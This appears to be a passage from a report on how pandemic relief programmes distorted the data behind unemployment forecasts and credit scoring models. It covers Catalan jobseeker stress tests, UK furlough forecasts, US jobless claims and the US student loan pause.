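| Gradient boosting | 0.763 | 28% | 0.696 | 35% | 6.7 points |
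| Actual long-term share | | 17% | | 36% | |

In the restricted set, the forest is clearly better than the rules. Of every 1,000 jobseekers, about 356 stayed unemployed for a year. At the main cut-offs the researchers tested, the points score found 303 of the 356 by flagging 797 people, and the forest found 306 by flagging 677. The score's large calibration error is weaker evidence against it, because the service never presented its points as a probability.

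Across all spells from 2022, every model predicted far too much long-term unemployment, the reverse of the German problem. Including the pandemic year in the training data accounts for a small part of the error. In 2020, 33% of new spells lasted a year, compared with 20% to 24% in the three years before, but leaving that year out would have lowered the average in the training data only from 25% to 22%. The inputs may also have contributed, because the work histories started in 2015 and so covered more years of possible unemployment for people who registered in 2022 than for people who registered in 2017.

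Relief may also have affected who counted as long-term unemployed. Junquera and Kern code registered workers on short-time schemes as unemployed, so someone with a job to return to could count as long-term unemployed. They do not report how many such cases there were.

Good calibration in the restricted set is weaker evidence than it looks. Between the two tests, the forest's average forecast rose by 8 percentage points, while the actual share rose by 19. The forecast was close in the second test mainly because the people in it were at much higher risk.

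### What the Catalan stress tests changed

Junquera and Kern call the restricted set a stress test, and ran another on jobseekers over 45 and on women over 45. These tests changed which people the models assessed, but not the benefit rules, short-time work or the state of the economy, so they give no direct evidence of how the models would perform under a new relief programme.

The random forest's AUC fell least when the people changed, dropping by 0.02 in the restricted set, compared with 0.07 for gradient boosting and 0.10 for logistic regression. Among older jobseekers, it identified 83% of long spells, compared with 77% for gradient boosting, but raised more false alarms. Junquera and Kern suggest that gradient boosting did worse because it concentrates on the cases it got wrong in training, which may be unusual ones that do not recur elsewhere. A random forest grows its trees separately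 and averages them, so the quirks of single trees tend to cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The forest also kept the share of jobseekers selected for help closer to the planned level. The researchers set one cut-off so that a tenth of past jobseekers would qualify. Based on their error rates, the same rule would have selected about 21% of jobseekers in 2022 with logistic regression but only 11% with the forest. An office with places for a tenth of jobseekers would have had room for only about half of those selected by the logistic regression.

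### Forecasting total unemployment in the UK

Workers on full furlough still count as employed, so furlough barely changes the unemployment rate but sharply reduces hours worked. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) compared 20 forecasting methods on monthly UK data that included both measures. The table shows each method's average squared error divided by that of an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the autoregression.

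| Method | Unemployment, three months ahead, 2011–2019 | Unemployment, three months ahead, 2011–September 2020 | Hours worked, one month ahead, 2011–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.77 | 2.59 | 1.27 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| Forest with linear equations | 0.94 | 1.33 | 0.69 |

Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, was the best of the 20 models at predicting unemployment before the pandemic. With nine months of 2020 included, its record was much worse than the autoregression's. The linear models relied on the past relationship between activity and jobs, so they forecast a collapse in employment that did not happen. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues credit government intervention for the mild response of unemployment.

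### Why trees cannot predict beyond the data

A decision tree sorts past cases into groups and predicts the average outcome of the group that a new case falls into. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Because an average cannot exceed the highest value that went into it, a forest cannot predict a larger rise in unemployment than the largest in its training data.

Suppose that in past recessions output fell by up to 6%, and each 1% fall added half a percentage point to unemployment. If output then falls by 20%, a linear model predicts that unemployment will rise by 10 points. A tree predicts perhaps 2.5 points, because it averages the worst past cases and can't predict a rise larger than any in its training data. If furlough holds the actual rise to 1 point, the tree's forecast is 1.5 points too high and the linear model's is 9 points too high. Without furlough, the linear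 model would be right and the tree's forecast would be 7.5 points too low. The forest's good record on UK unemployment may owe as much to this limit on its predictions as to anything it learned about the economy.

Hours worked were not cushioned in this way, and the ceiling on predictions made forecasts of hours less accurate. The hybrid in the last row of the table fits a small linear equation within each group of cases, so it can predict values outside the past range. It did well on hours one month ahead, but three months ahead all four hybrids in the study did worse on hours than the autoregression, one of them by a factor of 4.7.

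### American jobless claims under wider eligibility

In the United States, forecasters rely heavily on initial claims, the weekly number of new applications for unemployment benefits. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) describes the link between claims and unemployment as close to an accounting relationship, because people usually file a claim soon after losing a job. That link depends on who may claim and what they gain by claiming.

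In 2020, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people, contractors and gig workers, who could not get regular benefits, according to *Discretionary Extensions to Unemployment-Insurance Compensation and Some Potential Costs* (2023). It also temporarily added $600 a week to benefits and let people draw them for longer. In one week of March 2021, 684,000 people applied for regular benefits and another 242,000 for the new programme, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *One year later, unemployment insurance claims remain sky-high* (2021).

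Leaving out the 242,000 would remove the most obvious distortion, but the regular count had changed too. *Phantom jobless claims mask the labor market recovery* (2021), by the investment adviser NISA, compares early 2021 with the 19 earlier months when unemployment was between 6.0% and 6.2%. Claims averaged 377,000 a week in those months, about half the level of early 2021 at the same unemployment rate. A model fitted to the old relationship would have predicted much higher unemployment from the 2021 claims.

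Wider eligibility may explain part of this, for instance if states required people to apply for regular benefits and be refused before entering the new programme. NISA estimates that claims would have been 386,000 a week if they had kept their usual ratio to benefits paid, which suggests that many applications led to no payment. The Federal Reserve (2021) also noted that claims were hard to reconcile with unemployment, job postings and layoffs throughout the recovery.

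Counts of people already receiving benefits could also mislead. Axios' *Unreliable data is complicating the unemployment crisis* (2020) reported that the national total rose by 2.2 million in one week of 2020, but that California alone had added 2.3 million people to the new programme. Forecasters who saw only the national figure would have inferred a sudden rise in hardship.

Unemployment claims themselves were also hard to predict. PRISM, which combines past claims with Google searches about unemployment, estimated weekly claims from March to July 2020. It was the only method that consistently beat a naive forecast, according to *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (2020). Search data reflected the first surge quickly, whereas methods that relied on past claims often did worse than the naive forecast. But relief can distort searches too. Searches for "unemployment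 benefits extension" peaked in August 2020, when the president authorised an extra payment, so they partly measured interest in the policy.

The end of the disruption is hard to date. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports breaks in the risk of claiming unemployment insurance in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 for all five occupation groups examined. But the statistical procedure required at least 12 months between breaks, which may partly explain their even spacing. With breaks in April 2021 and April 2022, it could not have placed another in September 2021, when the federal programmes expired.

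### Tests since 2025

Newer tests often leave out the relief period. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a forecasting system, made up of several AI agents, that predicts weekly claims in American states. Before computing any results, its developers used policy dates to choose a period to exclude from scoring, March 2020 to September 2021. Including those months raises every method's average error by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, from a base of roughly 18% to 21%. Even outside that period, the system did slightly worse than a standard smoothing method.

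*4Cast Lab* (2026) reports a test covering 2010 to 2025, including April 2020, when American unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%. Linear models that had looked best on earlier data were 9% to 35% worse than assuming no change. Tree-based methods beat that assumption by up to 19% when forecasting a year ahead. The April 2020 jump dominates these errors, so the result is weak evidence of which method would do better in the next crisis.

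That jump also affects models that forecasters refit afterwards. Most fitting methods minimise squared errors, so a single extreme month can change the whole model, much as two half-years of relief did in the car loan calculation. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025), forecasts from models fitted this way became erratic after the outbreak, while those from models that penalised errors in proportion to their size stayed plausible. The proportional penalty limits the influence of April 2020, but it does not account for the effects of relief.

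Goulet Coulombe tested whether methods that worked before the pandemic still worked afterwards. He forecast quarterly American unemployment, leaving out 2020 and 2021. His own method, LGB+, adds simple linear terms to boosted trees, partly to make better use of predictors such as claims. The table again compares each method with an autoregression, this time using root mean squared error.

| Method | One quarter ahead, 2007–2019 | One quarter ahead, 2022–early 2025 | One year ahead, 2007–2019 | One year ahead, 2022–early 2025 |
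|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.86 | 1.51 | 0.85 | 1.46 |
| LGB+ | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained transformer | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Survey of professional forecasters | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Both tree methods went from forecasting better than the autoregression to forecasting worse. Plain boosted trees predicted a large spike in unemployment that never came, and LGB+ predicted a smaller one. By then their training data would have included 2020, so the ceiling on tree forecasts no longer ruled out a spike. Goulet Coulombe attributes the false alarms in his tests mainly to signals that had preceded earlier recessions and reappeared after interest rates rose in 2022.

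The professional forecasters' errors were about half the autoregression's when forecasting a year ahead. He attributes this to their judgement and up-to-date information, which purely statistical methods lack when policy shifts. The later test covers only 13 quarters, and the autoregression itself did badly in them, so the figures are better evidence of which methods avoided the worst mistakes than of how accurate each method was.

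## Credit records and borrower surveys from the US student loan pause

The US student loan pause comes closer to an experiment than the back-tests of mortgages and car loans, which could not isolate the effect of relief. It covered loans owned by the federal government but not loans on the same terms owned by banks, so researchers could compare the two groups of borrowers. During the pause, economists also asked borrowers whether they expected it to continue, and later checked who fell behind.

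### From the pause to the first defaults

In March 2020 the government suspended payments on its student loans, cut the interest rate to zero and stopped collecting on defaulted loans. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access*, Cooper and Haddix (2025) estimate that the pause covered about 90% of student debt and 38 million people. Only 17 million of these borrowers were making payments at the time, and those 17 million saved an average of $280 a month. The other 21 million had already suspended their payments, for instance because they were studying or out of work.

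The pause was supposed to last three months, but Presidents Trump and Biden extended it eight times, according to *Student Loan Policy Uncertainty Has Real Costs* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. Officials often called an extension the last one and then announced another, until Congress barred further extensions in 2023.

Credit records lagged far behind what borrowers were doing. The dates below come mainly from *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

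| Period | Payments | Credit records |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to September 2023 | None due | Loans already past due or in default become current |
| October 2023 to October 2024 | Due again | Missed payments do not appear |
| January to March 2025 | Due | First new delinquencies appear |
| October to December 2025 | Due | First new defaults appear |

A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments, so the first defaults appeared long after the first delinquencies. Someone who stopped paying in March 2020 and never resumed could have had a credit record free of student loan delinquency for almost five years.

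### How the pause changed credit scores

A credit score uses a person's credit record to rank how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. Payment history makes up 35% of the most widely used American score, according to FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume*. When the government relabelled late loans as current, scores rose even for people whose income and savings had not changed, an improvement Cooper and Haddix call "almost mechanical".

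The average credit score of student loan borrowers rose by 26 points between January 2020 and 2023, compared with 9 points for everyone else. The share of student loan borrowers with scores below 550 fell from 17% to 7%. But over the same period, student loan borrowers became more likely to fall 90 days behind on newly opened credit cards, car loans and personal loans. FICO found the same trend among people without student loans, so the pause cannot be the only cause.

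An invented example shows what this does to a lender. Suppose that before the pause, 8% of people with a score of 620 defaulted on a new credit card, and 14% of people with a score of 580. The pause then lifts 200 people from 580 to 620 by clearing their records, but their risk stays at 14%. They join 800 people who reached 620 without this help. The default rate at 620 is now:

(800 × 8% + 200 × 14%) / 1,000 = 9.2%

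The error is small for a lender with a broad mix of customers. But if half of a lender's applicants at 620 had cleared records, the rate would be 11%. The lender also can no longer tell the two groups apart, so both calibration and discrimination have worsened even though the scoring formula has not changed.

Some of the rise in scores may have been justified while the pause lasted, because an extra $280 a month makes it easier to pay a credit card bill. But a lender who approves a five-year car loan needs to know whether the borrower will keep paying after the extra money stops.

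### The same loans with different owners

Until 2010 the government ran two student loan programmes with the same terms. The Treasury lent the money in one, and private banks lent it with a government guarantee in the other. Colleges chose between the programmes, and many students probably never knew which kind of loan they had. In 2020 the government could legally pause only the loans it owned.

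Dinerstein, Yannelis and Chen (2023), in *Debt Moratoria*, used this accident to measure the effect of the pause. They followed about 300,000 borrowers whose payments the pause cut and 355,000 whose payments continued. Everyone in the sample had taken out their latest student loan in 2010 or earlier. The estimate is a difference between two changes:

effect of the pause = change for borrowers with paused loans − change for borrowers with unpaused loans

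Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as lockdowns and stimulus cheques. The method assumes that without the pause, outcomes in the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

Monthly student loan payments fell by $138 more in the paused group. The pause raised this group's credit scores by about 8 points and its other debts by about $1,200, or 3%. The extra cash did not make these borrowers less likely to fall behind on their other debts. Dinerstein and colleagues then split the sample by whether a borrower had ever been delinquent on any loan.

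| Effect of the pause | Previously delinquent | Never delinquent |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | +28 points | +2 points |
| Chance of student loan delinquency | −5 percentage points | No change |
| Mortgage debt | −$120 | +$917 |

Nearly all the new borrowing came from people whose credit scores hardly moved, and the people whose scores rose most did not take on more debt, so better scores are unlikely to explain the new borrowing. Dinerstein and colleagues conclude that the pause increased demand for credit, perhaps because borrowers could now afford a down payment or the first instalments on a new loan.

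This is a problem for forecasters even where scores are accurate. A borrower who uses the money freed up by a pause to take out a car loan will owe both student loan and car payments when the pause ends. A model fitted during the pause would be based on data from when such borrowers had only the car payment to make.

### Higher credit limits after erased defaults

Cooper and Haddix looked at credit card limits. Lenders set these, so they are better evidence of how lenders responded than the amounts people borrowed are. Among people aged 25 to 40, the average limit for federal student loan borrowers rose from $12,000 at the end of 2019 to $14,000 in early 2024, after adjusting for inflation. For people without student loans, it rose from $13,400 to $13,600.

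Borrowers who had defaulted on a student loan gained the most. The pause erased the default from their records, and their scores rose by an average of 33 points almost immediately, compared with 14 points for student loan borrowers without a default. Among people who already had good scores, between 670 and 739, those with an erased default had gained about $2,300 more in credit limits by mid-2023 than those who had never defaulted. Their card balances also rose more. Cooper and Haddix suggest that the default was one of very few negative marks on these people's records, so removing it made lenders much more willing to lend to them. The gains for people with lower scores were smaller, but the differences between the score bands were not statistically significant.

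*Did Student Loan Forbearance Push Distressed Borrowers Further into Debt?* (Levitt, 2023) describes a study by Sudheer Chava, Heather Tookes and Yafei Zhang of people who had missed student loan payments in the two years before the pandemic. The researchers matched borrowers whose loans were paused to similar borrowers with privately held loans. Credit scores in the paused group rose by nearly 70 points in the first year, and the researchers attribute 13.4 points of that rise to the pause. Credit card debt grew by an extra 12% and car debt by an extra 4.6%. About 16 months into the pause, delinquencies on these debts began to rise faster in the paused group, long before student loan payments resumed.

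These results conflict with Dinerstein and colleagues' finding that previously delinquent people did not borrow more. Differences between the samples may explain part of the conflict. Dinerstein and colleagues classed anyone who had ever been delinquent on any loan as previously delinquent, even if it was perhaps many years earlier, and their borrowers were older. Chava and co-authors studied people with recent student loan trouble, so clearing their records removed more recent information.

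None of the three studies observed lenders' decisions directly. People with more spare cash may have applied for more cards, which would raise their total credit limits even if lenders had ignored the change in scores. A lender could settle this with its own records by comparing applicants whose erased defaults lifted them just over its approval cut-off with those who remained just below it.

If lenders did respond to the scores, the pause worked partly through the scoring model. The government changed the model's inputs, the same formula produced higher scores, and lenders offered more credit to people whose finances had improved only temporarily, if at all. The model's own errors would then have caused some of the later defaults on that credit, a performative effect set off by a policy change. Levitt reports that mortgage debt did not rise among the distressed borrowers, and Tookes suggests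 that mortgage lenders may look well beyond the score.

### Defaults after payments resumed

About 1 million borrowers defaulted on federal student loans in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, the average credit score of these 3.6 million borrowers fell 91 points, from 567 to 476.

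The typical future defaulter's score of 567 already indicated high risk, even while the missed student loan payments were hidden. Scores were more misleading for people with better records. An analysis of credit records by the Century Foundation, a think tank, and the campaign group Protect Borrowers found that 7.9 million people became delinquent on student loans in the first three quarters of 2025. About 2 million of them had scores in the near-prime range or higher in 2024, and their average score fell from 680 to 580. A car lender with a cut-off of 650 would have accepted the average member of this group in 2024 and refused the same person a year later.

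Much of that drop reflects previously missing information, so the borrowers' finances did not necessarily collapse in 2025. Some had probably not made a payment since 2020.

The New York Fed's economists conclude that the new defaults were not concentrated among people who had been struggling before the pause. In 2019, nearly 30% of the new defaulters were up to date with their payments, and nearly half had no student loan yet or no payment due. About 20% were past due and 4% were already in default.

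But the people with no payment due in 2019 had not yet had the chance to fall behind. Among those who owed payments, about 24 in every 54, or 44%, were late or in default. The Century Foundation puts the delinquency rate for all borrowers with a payment due in 2019 at 9.2%. The two figures use somewhat different definitions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that late payments in 2019, a warning sign that the pause removed from credit records, still strongly predicted default six years later.

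Many of the defaulters were also behind on other debts. In early 2026, 56% of those with a credit card were past due on at least one, as were nearly 40% of those with a car loan and 20% of those with a mortgage. But student loan borrowers who were delinquent or in default held only 2.7% of all car debt and 2% of card debt. Forecasters could leave them out of a national estimate of car loan losses without much harm, but a lender that had expanded its lending to people with recently improved credit scores would need to account for them.

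### Why one measure gives 10% and another 25%

In the first quarter of 2026, 10.3% of student debt was at least 90 days late, according to the New York Fed (2026). The Century Foundation reports that nearly 25% of borrowers were delinquent in 2025. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of debt and the second is a share of borrowers, and they cover different periods.

The New York Fed calculates its delinquency rate by dividing the dollars that are at least 90 days late by all student debt, including the debt of people who don't have to pay yet. The Century Foundation counts people instead of dollars, leaves out anyone without a payment due, and treats a borrower as delinquent after 30 days. Many borrowers have no payment due. At Nelnet, one of the companies that collect payments for the government, 42% had their payments suspended, according to AEI's *Less Than Half of Student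 Borrowers Are Paying Their Loans*.

Suppose 40 out of 100 borrowers have no payment due and owe $50,000 each. The other 60 have payments due. Of these, 45 are up to date and owe $40,000 each, and 15 are at least 30 days late and owe $34,000 each. Twelve of those 15 are at least 90 days late.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a payment due, 30 days late | 15 / 60 | 25% |
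| All borrowers, 30 days late | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| All borrowers, 90 days late | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| All debt, 90 days late | $408,000 / $4.31 million | 9.5% |

The $34,000 is the average debt of delinquent borrowers in the Century Foundation's data, and the other figures are invented.

Delinquency in early 2026 was close to its pre-pandemic level by the New York Fed's measure, but had nearly tripled by the Century Foundation's. This is partly because the pause reset the New York Fed's count. Its pre-pandemic figure included loans that had become delinquent over many years, but the government had since marked those loans as current. Most of the 10.3% counted as delinquent in 2026 must therefore have become delinquent after payments resumed, either again or for the first time.

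The rate at which debt newly becomes 90 days late avoids this problem. For student loans, it was 0.70% at the end of 2024 and 16.19% a year later, according to the New York Fed. By the third quarter of 2026 it had dropped to 7.72%, although the share of all student debt that was seriously late had risen slightly to 10.9%, according to a news report on the bank's figures (Farrington, 2026). A forecaster watching only that share would conclude that repayment was still getting worse, even though fewer borrowers were newly falling behind.

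How accurate a forecast looks depends just as much on the choice of delinquency measure. In August 2023 the New York Fed asked borrowers how likely they were to miss payments once the pause ended. Liberty Street Economics inferred from the answers that delinquency would return to pre-pandemic levels after a delay. That forecast was about right for the share of debt that was delinquent, but far too low for the delinquency rate among borrowers with a payment due.

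### What borrowers expected from the government

Koustas, Weber and Yannelis (2026), in *Beliefs and Actions under Government Policy Uncertainty*, asked borrowers how likely they thought the government was to extend the pause or forgive their loans, then linked the answers to the same people's credit records and spending. Measuring both expectations and behaviour is a considerable advance, because studies of the Lucas critique usually have to infer expectations from what people later did.

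Borrowers who were optimistic about further pauses paid $40 less a month on their student loans. *Biden's flip-flopping on student loan promises made borrowers increase discretionary spending* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they were also 7.5 percentage points more likely to be 90 days delinquent by May 2025, after payments resumed. Those who were optimistic about forgiveness also paid $40 less a month, and spent $100 more on everyday goods. Koustas and colleagues estimate that mistaken beliefs could cost borrowers more than 43% of the original loan in the worst cases.

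Nearly half of the borrowers surveyed in 2022 expected loan forgiveness, according to Schrager in *Loan Forgiveness Made Students Worse Off, Then and Now*. The share fell to 25% after the Supreme Court struck down the government's forgiveness plan in 2023, and to about 10% after the 2024 election.

### Whether the beliefs caused the missed payments

The study included a randomised experiment. Its registration, Koustas, Weber and Yannelis (2026), in *Expectations and Student Loan Forgiveness*, describes showing borrowers news articles or politicians' statements chosen at random. Some were optimistic about forgiveness and some were pessimistic, and a few concerned the pause. Because chance decided who saw what, any later difference between the groups would be an effect of the information. If the articles changed behaviour only by changing beliefs, the effect of a belief could be calculated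 as:

effect of belief = difference in behaviour between the groups / difference in belief between the groups

For example, if the optimistic articles raised the expected chance of another pause by 10 percentage points and lowered payments by $4 a month, raising that chance from 0% to 100% would lower payments by $40 a month.

The main results appear to be correlations rather than experimental effects. The paper's abstract does not attribute the $40 or the 7.5 points to the random assignment, and an earlier abstract, listed in the American Economic Association's *Student Loans* (2025), describes the link between beliefs and payments as a comparison of more and less optimistic people. Optimists may differ from others in ways that also affect repayment. For example, people who are short of money have more reason to hope for another pause and are also more likely to fall behind. Inattention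 to financial news might also lead someone both to be wrong about the pause and to miss a bill.

The experiment was probably too small to establish the delinquency result by itself. The researchers planned to have credit records for about 10,000 people. Suppose that half of them saw optimistic articles, that these raised the expected chance of a pause by 10 points, and that 20% of borrowers later became delinquent. If the 7.5 points is the difference between certainty of a pause and certainty of none, the articles would raise delinquency by only 0.75 points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 points between two groups of 5,000. The articles would also have had to keep influencing people for three years, since the researchers planned to show them in April 2022 and measured delinquency in May 2025. (They registered the trial only in June 2026, so the registration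 cannot show which outcomes they had chosen in advance.)

The survey is therefore the most direct evidence so far that borrowers behaved as Lucas described. It links people's expectations of policy to their own repayments, and those expectations clearly responded to events. It isn't proof, because the evidence that expectations caused missed payments is still mainly a correlation.

The survey results are also consistent with both Lucas's account of expectations and Hendry's. Borrowers who had seen several extensions and expected another might have been reasoning about the government's incentives or assuming that the recent past would continue. Yannelis compared them to children who are told they can have another half hour before bedtime and expect to stay up all night.

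Expectations would explain only part of the rise in delinquency even if the correlation were entirely causal. If half of all borrowers were optimistic about another pause, their optimism would have raised the overall delinquency rate by half of 7.5 points, or 3.75 points. The delinquency rate reported by the Century Foundation rose by almost 16 points between 2019 and 2025, so expectations would account for less than a quarter of the increase.

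### Evidence from the forgiveness announcement

In August 2022 the government announced that it would cancel $10,000 to $20,000 of debt for most borrowers. If expected relief changes behaviour, the announcement should have had an effect before any debt was cancelled. Dinerstein and colleagues compared borrowers whose loans qualified with those whose loans did not, and found no change in borrowing, payments or delinquency. They point out that borrowers may have expected the courts to block the plan, which the courts later did. Many people had also expected forgiveness before the announcement, so they would have had less to react to.

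Salman and Xie's *Relief Beliefs* found that after the announcement, weekly sales rose by an extra 0.1% to 0.2% at shops in counties where the share of eligible borrowers was 1% higher. This can be consistent with Dinerstein and colleagues' result, because credit records would miss purchases made with cash or savings. But counties with many student loan borrowers also tend to have younger and better educated residents, whose spending may have been growing for other reasons.

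### Hardship, servicing and repayment plans

Many borrowers may have stopped paying because they could not afford to continue. The defaulters' late credit card and car payments support this, as does a survey cited by the Century Foundation in which 42% of borrowers reported having to choose between loan payments and basic needs. However, card and car loan delinquency across all borrowers did not jump in 2025 as student loan delinquency did. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the rate at which card debt became seriously late went from 7.18% to 7.13%, and the rate for car loans from 2.96% to 2.95%. Hardship could explain why certain people fell behind, and it may have begun well before 2025, but the restart of credit reporting, not hardship, explains the timing of the jump.

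The companies that handle federal loans, known as servicers, also made mistakes. Gioino mentions miscalculated bills, and the Century Foundation reports that the share of federal student loan complaints that received no timely response rose from 11.5% to 24.5% in the year to June 2025. *Financial Consequences of Student Loan Delinquency, Default, and Servicer Quality* (Welch, 2025) provides better causal evidence, because borrowers were assigned to servicers at random. Being assigned to a servicer with a higher default rate made a borrower about 6% more likely to default. That effect is far too small to explain a near-tripling of delinquency, although a comparison between servicers cannot detect failures that affected all of them.

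Welch also found that assignment to a worse servicer did not make borrowers more likely to show other signs of financial distress. A default caused by poor servicing is therefore weaker evidence of whether someone will repay a car loan than a default caused by lack of money. If servicing problems caused a larger share of defaults after the pause than before it, scoring models that still give every student loan default its pre-pause weight will now overstate some borrowers' risk, after understating it during the pause.

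Changes to repayment plans had a more direct effect. Income-driven plans set payments according to what a borrower earns, sometimes at zero. In February 2025, just as delinquencies were returning to credit records, the government withdrew the application form for these plans and halted processing for three months. It rejected 328,000 applications in August, and 734,000 were still waiting at the end of the year. Even if everyone in that queue had been delinquent, they would have made up only about 12% of the 6.3 million borrowers who were behind in September. The effect could be larger, because some people who needed a lower payment may have given up or never applied. A lender could account for this by including the payment each borrower owed in its model, without a theory of expectations.

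Borrowers may also have responded to the rules in force at the time. From October 2023 to October 2024, missing a student loan payment did not damage a borrower's credit score, while missing a card or car payment did. FICO predicted in 2023 that people who couldn't pay everything would skip the student loan. In January 2026, the government again suspended wage garnishment and other forced collection. Borrowers could have taken advantage of either rule without expecting any future relief.

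Lyu (2026), in *Behavioral Responses of Household Financial Decision-Making*, proposes that the pause changed people's spending habits. Using credit records up to 2024, Lyu compared borrowers by how much of their student debt the pause covered. At first, those with more paused debt fell behind on their other debts as often as those with less, or slightly less often. Their delinquencies rose later in the pause and again when payments resumed. Their payments on other debts increased gradually, whereas a standard model predicts an immediate jump.

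In Lyu's model, people judge their spending against what they have recently been used to. A long pause gets them used to spending more, and some would then rather miss a payment than cut back. Simulated pauses of three, six and nine months avoided the later rise in delinquency. But Lyu chose this model after seeing that the standard one did not fit, and people with private loans may differ from federal borrowers in ways the comparison does not account for. Spending would also rise gradually if each extension convinced more people that payments would never restart.

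Habits and expectations both make borrowers more fragile, which corresponds to a higher k in the earlier default equation. If expectations are the cause, announcing a credible end date at the start of the next programme should prevent much of the damage. But a long pause will do harm if habits are the cause, even when everyone knows when it will end.

Another 7 million or so borrowers, enrolled in an income-driven plan called SAVE, could help to separate these explanations. The government suspended their payments when opponents challenged the plan in court. Very few had started paying again by May 2026, so their credit records still reflected relief. The Century Foundation estimates that 1.7 million of them will become delinquent if they fall behind at the same 25% rate as other borrowers, and it expects more because they are financially weaker. They will resume payments when few people still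 expect forgiveness and missed payments appear on credit records. If Koustas and colleagues are right about expectations, these borrowers should fall behind less often than others with similar incomes and debts did in 2025. If habits or unaffordable payments matter more, they should fall behind just as often, or possibly more often after an even longer break.

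## Forecasts published while relief was running

In 2020, forecasters had to publish figures for unemployment and loan losses without knowing how long relief would last. Official predictions of UK unemployment and the reserves that US banks set aside against bad loans can now be compared with what happened. Both combine models with a great deal of human judgement, so neither shows how well AI, or any other model trained on data, forecasts on its own.

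### The UK furlough scheme and the July 2020 scenarios

The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, initially paid 80% of an absent worker's usual wages, up to £2,500 a month, while the worker stayed on the employer's payroll. From July 2020, employers could bring people back part-time and claim for the hours they didn't work. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion, according to HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023).

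The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the UK government's official economic forecasts. In July 2020, the OBR's *Fiscal sustainability report* set out three scenarios instead of a forecast, and warned that the central one was not necessarily the most likely. All three assumed that the furlough scheme would close in October, as the government had announced.

| | Upside | Central | Downside |
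|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output in 2020 | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Workers on furlough when it closes | 4.2 million | 4.6 million | 5.1 million |
| Share of furloughed workers who become unemployed | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Peak unemployment rate | 9.7% | 11.9% | 13.2% |

The OBR had little evidence for the shares in the third row. In one survey, 11% of furloughed workers were confident that they would lose their jobs when the scheme closed, and another 14% thought it fairly likely. The OBR used roughly 11% for its upside scenario and chose higher shares for the other two scenarios.

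Its wording also left some doubt about what the 15% was a share of. If it was a share of the 4.6 million people still on furlough at the end, 690,000 people would become unemployed, or about 2% of the labour force. *OBR FSR Spotlight* (2020), from the Resolution Foundation think tank, put the number at 1.3 million, or nearly 4% of the labour force. That figure implies 15% of everyone furloughed since the spring.

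Much of the predicted peak did not depend on furlough closing, because the OBR estimated that unemployment had already reached about 9% in the second quarter of 2020. That figure included people who had lost work but were not looking for it, whom official statistics class as inactive. Among the OBR's sources, payroll records showed about 500,000 fewer employees in May than in January, while firms' answers to a Bank of England survey implied around 2 million job losses. The OBR assumed that employment was 1.8 million below its March forecast.

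The official unemployment rate was only 4.1% in the three months to July. It would still have been below 6% if the 562,000 people who became inactive between January and April had been counted as unemployed. These survey figures were unusually uncertain, but they suggest that about 3 percentage points of the error came from misjudging current unemployment rather than from forecasting what would happen when furlough ended.

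### Other forecasts for the same closing date

In August 2020, the Bank of England predicted that unemployment would peak at only 7.5%. Leslie and Smith (2020), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, trace the gap between this and the OBR's prediction to two assumptions. The Bank expected output to fall by 9.5% in 2020, compared with 12.4% in the OBR's central scenario, partly because it had seen more data on the recovery. It also expected most furloughed workers to return to their jobs. Hiring and firing are expensive, so firms often keep more staff than they need through a bad period.

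The two views implied different changes in output per hour worked. It would jump if firms shed mainly low-paid workers, but fall if they kept staff with too little to do. In the three months to July, hours and output fell by about the same proportion. Leslie and Smith thought this fitted the Bank's view better, although they warned against reading much into early data.

In *Prospects for the UK Economy*, published by the independent National Institute of Economic and Social Research, Lenoël, Macqueen and Young (2020) forecast that unemployment would reach nearly 10% by the end of 2020 if furlough closed in October. They also modelled an eight-month extension, at a direct cost of about £10 billion. The extension would keep 1.2 million people on furlough who would otherwise lose their jobs, and initially lower the unemployment rate by 3.5 percentage points.

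Lenoël and colleagues added that announcing an extension early might save roughly another million jobs, because some employers were probably already laying people off in the expectation that furlough would close. If so, two governments could end furlough on the same day and see different job losses, depending on what they had told employers beforehand. A model that included only the current level of support would not predict this difference.

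The government extended the scheme in stages until September 2021. Official unemployment averaged 4.8% in the financial year to March 2021 and never came near the Bank's forecast of 7.5%. The Bank's forecast was the closest, but that is weak evidence that it understood furlough best, because all three institutions had forecast the effects of an October 2020 closure that did not happen.

### From 12% to 4%

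The OBR's predicted unemployment peak fell from 11.9% in July 2020 to 7.5% in November and 6.5% in March 2021. The OBR's *Overview of the March 2021 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2021) attributes the last cut partly to the latest furlough extension. The OBR also estimated that without that extension and other new support, about 300,000 more people would have been unemployed at the end of 2021, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme employment* (2021). That is nearly 1% of the labour force, so the new policies could account for most of that one-point cut.

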